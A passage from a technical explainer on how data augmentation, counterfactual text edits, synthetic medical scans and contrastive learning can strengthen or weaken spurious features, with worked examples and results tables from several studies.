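| Similar types of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Different objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Classes with practically the same meaning | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

The academic gown is a real case of a spurious association, unlike the confusion of "sunglass" with "sunglasses", which is hardly a mistake. A small crop of a graduation photograph may contain only the mortarboard, but it is still labelled "academic gown". Networks trained on such crops tend to label a picture of a mortarboard alone "academic gown" too. Cropping here blurs the cells rather than filling or emptying them, because it produces images that keep the irrelevant feature and the label but lose the core feature.

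### Changing the crops of the right class

Balestriero and colleagues turned cropping off for the classes it hurts, but accuracy on those classes still fell. They suggest that exempting 1% to 5% of the classes hardly changes cropping's overall influence on the network.

Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. ImageNet has separate classes for cars and wheels, and a small crop of a car can look just like a photograph of a wheel. Because the crop is still labelled "car", the network learns to label wheels as cars. Turning off cropping for wheel images leaves the misleading car crops in place and gives the network less varied views of wheels, so it makes more sense to crop the car images less.

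They therefore looked for the classes that networks wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger. For each of these classes, they chose the lower bound that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives combined. They kept the 8% bound for the other classes.

| Cropping policy | Accuracy, all classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% bound for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
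| 60% bound for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for the classes that cropping hurts | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted bound for 10 classes that networks wrongly name | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
| Adjusted bound for 50 such classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Exempting the affected classes lowered their accuracy by another 11 points. Adjusting the crops of the classes that networks confused with them recovered 2.4 points of the 5.2-point difference in their accuracy between the 8% and 60% bounds, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. A vision transformer gained about 3 points on its affected classes when the researchers adjusted ten classes. The gains on new photographs may be smaller, because the researchers seem to have chosen the classes and bounds from errors on the validation images they also used to report accuracy.

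### How a correct example can mislead

Much of the harm from cropping comes from false labels, but adding correctly labelled examples can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* for linear models with more weights than the data can determine. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the model takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm fit. The kernel models described earlier have the same tendency.

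Their simplest case has three features, each with its own weight. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2, so the second feature is irrelevant. The only training example has feature values (0, 0, 1), and its correct answer is 2. The minimum-norm fit has weights 0, 0 and 2. The first weight is wrong because the example contains no information about it, but the second is correctly 0.

If we now add an example with the values (1, 1, 0) and the correct answer 1, any first and second weights that sum to 1 will fit it. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is ½ and ½. The model has learned something true about the first feature, but it gives the irrelevant second feature the same weight.

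Whether the error rises depends on how much each feature varies in the population. If the features are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, the expected squared error is the sum of each feature's variance times the square of the error in its weight. With a variance of 1 for the first feature and 5 for the second, the error goes from

1 × 1² + 5 × 0² = 1

to

1 × (½)² + 5 × (½)² = 1.5.

If both variances were 1, the same addition would halve the error. With these true weights, it increases the error whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

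For the general case, Raghunathan and colleagues divide the change into a benefit and a possible cost:

error before − error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

Here v is the part of the true weights that the added examples reveal, w is the part that stays hidden, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the features. The first term is never negative. In the worked case, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0), so the first term is 1.5 and the second is −2. The sum is −0.5, so the added examples make the model worse by 0.5.

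The proof also shows that an addition can't raise the error if all features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if the examples together cover every direction in which inputs can differ. Adding (1, 0, 0) with its correct answer, 1, would be enough here, because it has the first feature without the second and so forces the weights to 1 and 0. The harmful addition supplied one combination of the two features, but not the ones that would have separated them. This resembles partial exposure, where a correctly labelled purple circle made kernel models rely more on shape.

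The evidence from neural networks is less direct. Raghunathan and colleagues studied adversarial training, which adds tiny alterations chosen to make the current model misclassify images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This training increased errors on unaltered images, but by less when there were more labelled images. That fits their account, in which the harm comes from gaps in the data. It fits less well with the view that no classifier can be accurate on both altered and unaltered images, because more data would not help if that were true.

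One remedy, robust self-training, trains a model on the altered examples while keeping its predictions on unlabelled images close to those of an ordinary model. For linear regression without noise, this provably does not increase the ordinary model's error on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training was more accurate than adversarial training on both altered and unaltered images.

### Making a misleading feature harder to learn

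Developers can also benefit from this sensitivity to which features vary. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) argues that augmentation changes how easily a network learns each feature. For example, slightly blurring black-and-white photographs of cows on grass removes much of the grass's fine texture but leaves the cow's outline. The cow then becomes the easier feature to learn, although the number of cows on grass has not changed.

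Augmentation can also help a network learn a rare form of the core feature. Suppose 90 of 100 photographed cows face right. A network could learn what right-facing cows look like and memorise the other ten. Adding a mirror image of every photograph gives 100 cows facing each way, so the network can no longer easily memorise the left-facing ones.

Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network. Each training example contains one of several useful features and a patch of strong random noise. Without augmentation, the network learns the common useful features and fits the remaining examples by memorising their noise. If augmentation makes the useful features equally common, the network learns them all. The proof assumes that the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, and that training lasts for a particular time.

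In an experiment on images with a spurious feature, only that feature was shifted, at random and by up to two pixels, in each pass through the data. Test performance improved significantly. The number of examples in each cell stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from blurring the spurious feature.

These results are compatible with those of Raghunathan and colleagues. In the proof, augmentation covers all the useful features equally, whereas the harmful addition in the three-feature case covered only one combination. The pixel experiment disturbed the spurious feature and left the core feature intact, which developers can rarely do with real photographs.

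*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) gives a formula for calculating what happens when an alteration disturbs both. If the alterations leave the answers unchanged, training on endless altered copies amounts to fitting the average copy of each example with a penalty on the weights. If the alterations also disturb each feature independently, the penalty for a feature is its squared weight times the variance they add to it.

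Suppose that an animal and its background are each coded as +1 or −1, and that both match the label in every training example. The minimum-norm fit gives each a weight of 0.5. If augmentation adds random noise with variance *s* to the animal and *t* to the background, the best weights minimise

(1 − *w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ)² + *sw*ₐ² + *tw*ᵦ²,

where *w*ₐ is the weight of the animal and *w*ᵦ the weight of the background. At the minimum, *sw*ₐ equals *tw*ᵦ, so the model relies less on whichever feature the augmentation disturbs more:

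| Noise variance, animal | Noise variance, background | Weight of animal | Weight of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

Small crops are likely to resemble the case in the last row when the animal takes up a small part of the picture and grass fills the rest. This agrees with Ilse and colleagues' argument that an augmentation has to weaken the misleading signal more than the useful one.

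Morisset and colleagues apply their formula to networks in which only the final layer learns. They divide the test error into variance, which comes from the random choice of training examples, and bias, which remains after averaging over many training sets. In their experiments with artificial data, when the network's features did not match those that generated the answers, stronger augmentation substantially reduced variance but did not steadily increase bias, although one might expect it to.

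*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data, and relates that limit to the greatest distance an augmentation can move an input. Small movements barely reduce the model's dependence on individual examples, while large ones make the training data unlike the real data, so a moderate strength gives the best balance. This analysis and the earlier one concern average error, which can fall while results for a rare class or cell get worse. On ImageNet, a minimum crop size of 10% gave the best average accuracy of any single minimum, yet a few classes did much better with milder crops.

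### Text edits that reverse the label

Blurring the right feature is harder in text, where changing one word can change the meaning of the whole. Another approach is to change the core feature on purpose and leave everything else alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this method in 2020, as Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They asked people to make the smallest edit that would reverse a text's label, then trained models on the original and edited versions together. Training data made this way is called counterfactually augmented data.

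Suppose a positive film review reads, "I loved this horror film and stayed for the credits." An editor changes "loved" to "hated" and the label to negative. The word "horror" now appears once with each label, so it no longer helps to predict the label. The main attraction of this method is that the developer never had to identify "horror" as a problem.

But the words "stayed for the credits" also appear with both labels now. They are weaker evidence than "loved", but people who stay for the credits have usually enjoyed the film. Suppose that 100 original reviews contain each expression and that editors reverse every review by changing only "loved" or "hated":

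| Expression | Positive, before | Negative, before | Positive, after | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 30 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| "stayed for the credits" | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The edits remove the useful association as completely as the misleading one. A model trained on these pairs could misclassify "My friends walked out, but I stayed for the credits", which contains neither "loved" nor "hated".

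Joshi and He analyse this problem in a linear model. The model learns to ignore all the irrelevant features if the edits change every core feature, but if they change only some, it treats the remaining core features as irrelevant too. In their set-up, the core features together are as informative as the irrelevant ones, and the irrelevant ones stop predicting the label at test time. Editing only some core features is then worse than editing none if the edited ones account for less than about 77% of the core signal, measured by the squared distance between the classes. With ten equally informative core features, editing seven would be worse than editing none.

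They also tested the idea on sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset like MultiNLI in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each training set had 1,400 examples. One contained only ordinary examples, while the others had 700 originals and 700 edited versions, all with the same kind of edit. The model was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and the figures are average accuracies over five runs:

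| Training data | Test: word swapped | Test: words inserted | Test: phrase replaced | Test: quantity changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word swaps or insertions helped with edits of the same kind and hurt with all the other kinds in the table. The largest loss was 14 points, for models trained on insertions and tested on negation. Training on phrase replacements gave more even results, probably because they include many different changes. On a separate test of deletions, training on either insertions or phrase replacements beat training on ordinary examples by about four points.

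The results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on replaced phrases from 69.0% to 80.8%, and on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. However, only 683 of the 9,427 training examples came from the edited data, so the others could still teach the model about features that the editors had not changed.

A mixture of edits might avoid the problem. When Joshi and He kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples but included more kinds of edit, accuracy on a different dataset, MultiNLI, went up. But collecting more edited data did not keep helping. Edited examples did better than ordinary ones when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and worse when there were more. Joshi and He suspect that the editors kept making the same kinds of change, while each new ordinary example could bring new features.

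Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, also found that adding edited examples improved accuracy on other datasets no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. The edited examples made some models less robust on difficult test examples. If writing a new example takes as long as editing an old one, as earlier research suggests, there is little reason to pay people for the edits.

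*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) tests edits to film reviews that are generated automatically and go beyond the minimum. Training on them gave higher accuracy than training on the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues in most tests on other kinds of text, but the human edits remained better for classifying other human-edited reviews. The results support using more varied edits, although the two sets also differed in that people wrote one and the other was generated automatically.

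Editing an example to reverse its label fills in missing combinations of label and feature for every feature the editor leaves alone. If a training set had no positive horror reviews, editing the negative ones would supply them. This helps when the unedited feature is irrelevant to the label, but it removes useful information when the feature is part of what the label means.

### When one shortcut replaces another

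Edits can also introduce patterns of their own. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true statement into a contradiction. In SNLI, most sentences with negation words were already contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased this imbalance.

They tested the effect on sentence pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. One test added the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair. Models trained on ordinary examples scored 57.5%, and those trained on the same number of edited and original examples scored 49.6%. On naturally written sentences from MultiNLI, the figures were 63.3% and 55.7%. The edits were intended to remove spurious associations, but they strengthened the one between negation and contradiction. They also made sentence pairs with many words in common more likely to carry the label "follows from".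 On a test of that shortcut, models scored below 10% with or without edited data, which was too low to tell whether the edits had made the problem worse.

The editors added many contradictions containing "not" but few other sentences containing it, so the word became a stronger sign of contradiction. This imbalance is closer to partial exposure than the loss of unedited core features is.

Something similar could happen in the invented dataset of cows and camels, where pasted copies split each animal evenly between grass and sand. Suppose that pasting leaves a visible edge around the animal:

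| | Grass, no edge | Grass, pasted edge | Sand, no edge | Sand, pasted edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 0 | 50 | 400 |
| Camel | 10 | 480 | 490 | 0 |

A classifier could label ordinary photographs by the ground and reverse its answer whenever it sees an edge. It would get 1,820 of the 1,880 images (97%) right without using the animal, compared with 94% using the ground alone before augmentation. It would still label a real photograph of a camel on grass "cow".

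The table of animals and grounds looks balanced because it doesn't include the edge. The developer could make the edge useless by also pasting cows onto new pictures of grass and camels onto new pictures of sand, in equal numbers, so that an edge appears equally often with every combination of animal and ground. The same precaution applies to any added examples with a recognisable style, including the safety examples that developers add to a language model's training data.

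Cropping may replace one shortcut with another less visibly. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work by Hermann and colleagues in which smaller minimum crops made networks rely more on texture. A small crop cuts through an object's outline but preserves its surface texture, which fits the idea that networks shift towards whatever the augmentation disturbs least. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite Shah and colleagues' finding that standard augmentation increased reliance on spurious features compared with no augmentation. These findings also matter for contrastive learning, which often pairs two crops of the same picture.

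### Synthetic scans for under-represented patients

A generator can produce new examples for a rare cell instead of reusing the same few originals. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tried this with chest CT scans. The task was to distinguish COVID-19 from normal lungs in single images, or slices, from a scan. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to produce slices for a given sex, age group and diagnosis. They generated 2,000 slices for each of the 20 combinations, 40,000 in total.

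They scored classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predictions agree with the true labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The table gives the mean score over ten groups defined by sex and age, and the score in the worst group:

| Training data | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
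| Real slices with the two diagnoses balanced | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| All real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 500 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

With plenty of real data, the synthetic slices nearly doubled the worst-group score and raised the mean. With only 500 real slices, both scores were lower than for the classifier trained on all the real data. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the synthetic slices did harm here because they outnumbered the real ones by 80 to 1, so the generator's flaws dominated. But they did not train a classifier on the 500 real slices alone. It might have scored even lower, in which case the synthetic slices would have helped.

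Training order seems to have a clearer effect. A classifier trained first on the synthetic slices and then on 585 real ones did much better in the worst group than one trained on a similar collection all at once. The second stage also used a learning rate ten times lower, so each step changed the weights less. Ibrahim and colleagues think the first stage builds a useful representation and the second adjusts the decision boundary to real scans.

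When the first stage used 58,499 synthetic slices with the same uneven mix of patients as the real data, the mean score across all amounts of real data in the second stage was about 0.12 lower than with balanced synthetic data. It also stayed below the score from real data alone, so the improvement with balanced data didn't come just from having more images.

The comparison with real data is less favourable than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the two-stage classifier as needing only 1% of the real data, but the generator had learned from another 62,829 real slices. They also call these the held-out real reference for their training experiments. If they tested the classifiers on those slices, the synthetic slices may have carried details of the test patients into training, which would inflate every result with synthetic data.

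The generator produced enough slices to fill all 20 cells, but some may not have shown the requested kind of patient. Separate classifiers recognised the requested sex in about 85% of synthetic slices, but the requested age group in only 33 to 37%, where guessing among the five groups would give 20%. This may be because age is hard to judge from a single slice, even of a real scan. If the problem is instead the generator, slices for different age groups are not fully distinct, and the classifier could learn less about the rarest patients than the equal count of 2,000 slices per cell implies.

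## Contrastive learning: when the chosen pairs teach the wrong similarity

Contrastive learning often starts from the same altered copies as augmentation, but it trains a network to represent two copies of one photograph alike. The copies are random crops, usually with their colours shifted too. This training needs no labels, so developers can use a very large collection and later add a small classifier for their task.

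### The contrastive loss

Each comparison starts from one input, the anchor. A positive is an input that the network should represent like the anchor, such as the other crop of the same photograph. A negative is one that it should represent differently, usually a crop of another photograph in the same batch (the inputs that a program processes together in one training step). The network that computes the representations, called the encoder, scales each one to length 1, so the similarity of two inputs lies between −1 and 1. The most common loss is InfoNCE:

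loss = −log [ exp(*s*₊/τ) / (exp(*s*₊/τ) + exp(*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*ₘ/τ)) ]

Here *s*₊ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, and *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are its similarities to the *m* negatives. The developer chooses the temperature τ, which must be positive. The fraction works like the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates.

Suppose the anchor is a crop of a cow on grass, and the negatives are a camel on sand and a penguin on snow. The anchor has a similarity of 0.9 to the other crop of the cow, 0.5 to the camel and 0.1 to the penguin. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1.22, so the fraction is 6.05/9.99, or 0.61, and the loss is 0.50.

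Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and reducing the other two. With only these three photographs, the loss is lowest when the encoder gives both crops of a photograph the same representation and places the representations of the three photographs 120 degrees apart. The similarities are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the loss is 0.09.

An encoder that detects only the ground can reach this minimum, because grass, sand and snow are all different and both crops of a photograph show the same one. An encoder that detects only the animal can reach it too. Once the encoder separates the photographs by their ground, learning about the animals can't reduce the loss any further, a problem researchers call feature suppression. A classifier later trained on these representations to recognise cows would have little information about the animals.

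### Digits on photographs

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) say in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that they were the first to study feature suppression systematically. They took photographs from ImageNet and copied a handwritten digit onto nine fixed places in each, before any cropping. They then trained encoders on these images with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. To find out what an encoder had learned, they froze it and trained two linear classifiers on its representations, one to recognise the digits and one to recognise the objects in the photographs.

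As the number of different digit images increased, accuracy on the digits rose and accuracy on the objects fell steeply. When there are only a few digit images, many photographs in a batch carry the same one, so the encoder must use other features to tell them apart. As more are added, the digit alone becomes nearly enough to distinguish the photographs. The digits had little effect on networks trained by ordinary supervised learning on the object labels.

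In another experiment they placed two digits on an empty canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other grew from 20 to 80 pixels. These are the accuracies on the small digit:

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
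| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature the encoder had learned almost nothing about the small digit. It still recognised the large digit about 99% of the time.

The most extreme test attached a random number to each picture, in extra channels that stayed the same in both views. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture entirely. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 about 97% of pictures would have a unique number. A larger batch would produce more repeats, but Chen and colleagues found that the batch has to grow exponentially with the number of bits, so 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion.

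The encoder fails to learn the core feature. This harm can occur without the uneven cells of partial exposure, because random numbers are not associated with any label.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic, but ordinary photographs have a similar problem. Two crops of the same picture usually have similar colours, so SimCLR shifts colours at random. Without that step, its representations are much worse.

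### Harder negatives trade one feature for another

More training would not necessarily have helped these encoders. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that, with unlimited negatives and evenly spread features, an encoder that discards a given feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that keeps it. They also trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that each combine one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse.

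One response is to use harder negatives, meaning ones that the encoder currently represents much like the anchor. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, because it gives the most similar negatives more influence. In the cow example, the camel contributes 69% of the total from the two negatives at a temperature of 0.5, and 98% at 0.1.

Robinson and colleagues tried both methods on Trifeature. With easy negatives, the encoders represented colour well and the other two features badly. With hard negatives, they represented shape and texture better but colour worse. Another of their proofs explains this trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, any encoder that minimises the loss discards that feature. For an encoder that relies on colour, the hard negatives are mostly images of the same colour as the anchor. Concentrating on them forces the encoder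 to learn shape, but it also makes colour useless for distinguishing the positive from the negatives.

Robinson and colleagues also propose a way to avoid trading one feature for another. During training, they subtract a small amount from the anchor's similarity to the positive and add it to the anchor's similarity to each negative. This imitates removing the features the encoder currently uses to tell the positive from the negatives. They train on the average of the altered and ordinary losses, so training favours keeping old features while learning new ones. The encoder represented all three Trifeature features better at every temperature tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

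The problem has persisted beyond these early methods. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports that SimCLR and a similar method, MoCo-v2, still learned colour and texture on Trifeature but did poorly on shape. It also finds that CLIP, a widely used model trained on pairs of images and captions, gives nearly the same representation to some pictures that differ in the direction an object faces.

### Crops that lose the bird but keep the water

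In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied datasets with known spurious associations, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and traced part of the problem to the standard alterations. As with the crops of academic gowns, a random crop of a waterbird on a lake may lose most of the bird but will nearly always contain some water. The positive pair then has only the background in common.

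They analyse a simple case with two classes, two backgrounds and four cells of equal size. What matters is how often an altered picture from one cell looks as if it came from another. Take these invented probabilities for a waterbird on water:

| The altered picture looks like | Probability |
|---|---|
| A waterbird on water | 0.60 |
| A landbird on water | 0.25 |
| A waterbird on land | 0.11 |
| A landbird on land | 0.04 |

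The background stays the same with probability 0.85 and changes with probability 0.15, a difference of 0.70. The class stays the same with probability 0.71 and changes with probability 0.29, a difference of 0.42. If the other cells behave the same way, the encoder that minimises their version of the loss has one coordinate for the background and one for the class, and the size of each is the square root of its difference. The sizes are 0.84 for the background and 0.65 for the class. The encoder therefore separates pictures more by background than by class, even though every cell is equally common.

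Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier trained on such representations will rely on the background. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the representation in their proof still contains the class, and a classifier trained on all four cells could use it. The classifier would rely on the background if the labelled data let it use either feature, or if the encoder could represent only the stronger one.

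Their measurements support the assumption behind the proof. For each pair of cells, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and recorded its errors on altered pictures. They did the same with the representations from an encoder trained on the original, unbalanced data. The attribute in the table is the irrelevant feature, such as the background in Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Altered pictures: class confused | Altered pictures: attribute confused | Representations: class confused | Representations: attribute confused |
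|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 44.9% | 9.4% |

In all four datasets, the alterations hid the class more often than the attribute. The classifier would probably have made some of its errors on altered pictures on the originals too, because birds are harder to recognise than backgrounds. The clearest case is the Waterbirds representations, where a classifier given two birds on the same background confused waterbirds with landbirds almost as often as if it had guessed between two equally common classes.

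If cells of equal size don't prevent the problem, then balancing the data before contrastive training may not help. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this by cutting all cells to the same size, or by repeating pictures from the rare ones. In every case they trained the final classifier on balanced data. The table gives the original worst-group accuracy and the change in percentage points:

| Dataset | Original data | Cells cut to equal size | Rare cells repeated |
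|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| Coloured digits | 75.4% | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with a spurious feature | 43.4% | −14.4 | −19.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The theory explains why balancing often fails to help, but it does not predict a loss of 19 points. Cutting cells may do harm partly because it discards data, and the other method may do harm partly because the model memorises a few repeated pictures.

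The 48.3% on Waterbirds is also far below what last-layer retraining achieved with networks that had learned from labels. Some of the difference arises because Hamidieh and colleagues started from random weights, and they expect better results from encoders already trained on ImageNet. The problem occurs with or without negative pairs. They mostly used SimSiam, which only draws positive pairs together, but SimCLR, which also uses negatives, scored 43.8%.

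Their remedy changes the encoder instead of the pictures. They pass one view through the normal encoder and the other through a copy in which the smallest weights of the later layers are set to zero. This is meant to stop the full encoder from relying on whatever those weights contribute. With SimSiam, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds and from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift. The Waterbirds representations still confused the classes 44.6% of the time, so most of the original problem remained.

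### More speech, less emotion

Contrastive learning can also pair different kinds of data, such as a recording and its caption, with the captions of other recordings as negatives. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, describes a model of this kind that was trained on more speech, including about 150,000 clips of single spoken words and 70,000 of people reading aloud. Its accuracy at identifying 35 spoken keywords then rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at identifying the emotion in a voice fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

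The obvious remedy is to add recordings whose captions mention emotion. Tonmoy collected 29,428 of them and compared them with CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which 91 actors speak twelve fixed sentences in six emotional tones. Tonmoy trained two copies of the same model further, one on each set, for about 2.6 passes through the data.

| Further training | Emotion | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 89.4% |
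| CREMA-D | 50.8% | 84.5% |
| Collected clips, original captions | 21.0% | 92.9% |
| Collected clips, original captions (mean of three later runs) | 22.1% | 93.0% |
| Collected clips, 16 captions about emotion only (mean of three runs) | 31.0% | 90.3% |

The small set restored emotion recognition to well above its original level, so the model had the capacity to recognise both emotions and words. The set four times larger had no effect, although every caption in it described an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter.

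Tonmoy's explanation is that the encoder didn't need emotion to match the collected clips to their captions. If a caption mentions a man yelling near some ducks, an encoder can find the right recording by detecting the ducks. CREMA-D contains only twelve sentences, so words and background sounds are much less useful for telling its clips apart. By contrast, each spoken-word clip had a single word as its caption, so the encoder only needed to recognise that word.

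He tested this explanation on the collected clips without changing the audio. Putting clips with similar scenes in the same batch, which made the negatives harder, did not help. Emotion accuracy was 22.2%, against 23.1% with random batches. Replacing the 25,392 different captions with 16 that mentioned only the tone of voice raised emotion accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, but keyword accuracy fell by almost three points.

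He attributes the difference to identical captions. In samples of 128 clips, 56% of the CREMA-D clips had exactly the same caption as another clip, compared with 4% of the collected ones. The repetition itself is unlikely to have helped, since an encoder learns nothing about emotion when it can't separate two clips with the same caption. A simpler explanation is that the new captions left out the ducks, so they differed only in the emotion they described. Similar scenes can still differ in small details, which may be why grouping them had no effect.

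Tonmoy accepts that the new captions are a form of supervision, and using them could be seen as ordinary training with emotion labels. But Tonmoy points out that the original captions contained the same information and it had no effect. The study covers a single model, and only the last two rows of the table come from repeated runs. The emotion test also uses actors and matched sentences, much like CREMA-D, which probably favours CREMA-D. On a test with improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

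### Captions that are wrong by one word

CLIP also learns from captions, and it often fails to distinguish a correct caption from one that a small change has made wrong. For a photograph of brown grass, it gave "brown grass" a score of 0.236 and "blue grass" 0.240. Many researchers have tried to correct this by fine-tuning CLIP on hard-negative captions, which they make by replacing or swapping words in a correct caption so that it no longer fits the picture.

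Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, show that this can make models reject captions that have been changed slightly but are still correct, which they call hard positives. One of the fine-tuned models scored "brown grass" (0.152) above "blue grass" (0.143), as intended, but scored the hard positive "chestnut grass" lower than both (0.134). Ordinary CLIP had scored "chestnut grass" highest of the three.

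The test used 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. To pass, a model had to score both correct captions above the wrong one. People did this with 99% accuracy. CLIP's score was 12.9% lower than on the older test with only one correct caption, according to the paper's abstract (the introduction gives 14.9%). The scores of seven fine-tuned versions fell further, by up to 38.7%.

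Some of the fall is inevitable because the new test is stricter, and ordinary CLIP's result gives a rough idea of how much. The fine-tuned models also started from higher scores, so a larger fall does not by itself mean that they ended up below ordinary CLIP. Their mistakes are better evidence of harm. More often than before, they ranked the wrong caption above one correct caption but below the other, which suggests that they were reacting to the edit instead of its meaning.

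This case resembles partial exposure more closely than the others in this section. The core feature is whether the caption fits the picture, and the irrelevant feature is whether someone has edited its wording:

| | Fits the picture | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | The image's own caption | Captions of other images |
| Edited wording | Missing | Hard negatives |

Before fine-tuning on hard negatives, the bottom row is empty, as in the zero-shot condition. The hard negatives fill one of its two cells, so edited wording always goes with a wrong caption. The models got worse on the other cell, where the wording is edited but the caption is still correct. The match is imperfect, because CLIP had already seen many ways of describing similar pictures in its original training, and Kamath and colleagues did not measure EvR.

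To supply the missing hard positives, they fine-tuned CLIP on 591,753 of them together with hard negatives. The resulting model kept most of the improvement on the older tests and did better than the other fine-tuned models on the new one. The kind of edit mattered, as it did for the edited text in the previous section. Training on correct captions with swapped phrases helped with other swaps but not with replaced words, and training on correct captions with replaced words helped only with other replacements. Adding captions completely rewritten by a language model, as some of the earlier methods did, was not enough to solve the problem.

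### Pairs chosen to break the association

All of these failures come from particular pairs, and different pairs can teach the encoder to ignore the irrelevant feature. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) chooses positives that share the anchor's class but differ in the irrelevant feature, and negatives that share the irrelevant feature but belong to another class. For a waterbird on water, the positives are waterbirds on land and the negatives are landbirds on water, so an encoder that used only the background would get every comparison wrong.

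As mentioned earlier, the method uses an ordinary classifier's guesses instead of labels for the irrelevant feature. The guesses matched the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and the person's sex in 84.0% of CelebA images. Zhang and colleagues also tried less careful ways of choosing the pairs:

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
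|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without pairs | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Pairs chosen by class alone | 62.3% | 96.8% | 61.5% | 90.4% |
| Negatives chosen only by class | 82.2% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Negatives chosen only by the guess | 86.1% | 93.6% | 75.0% | 88.2% |
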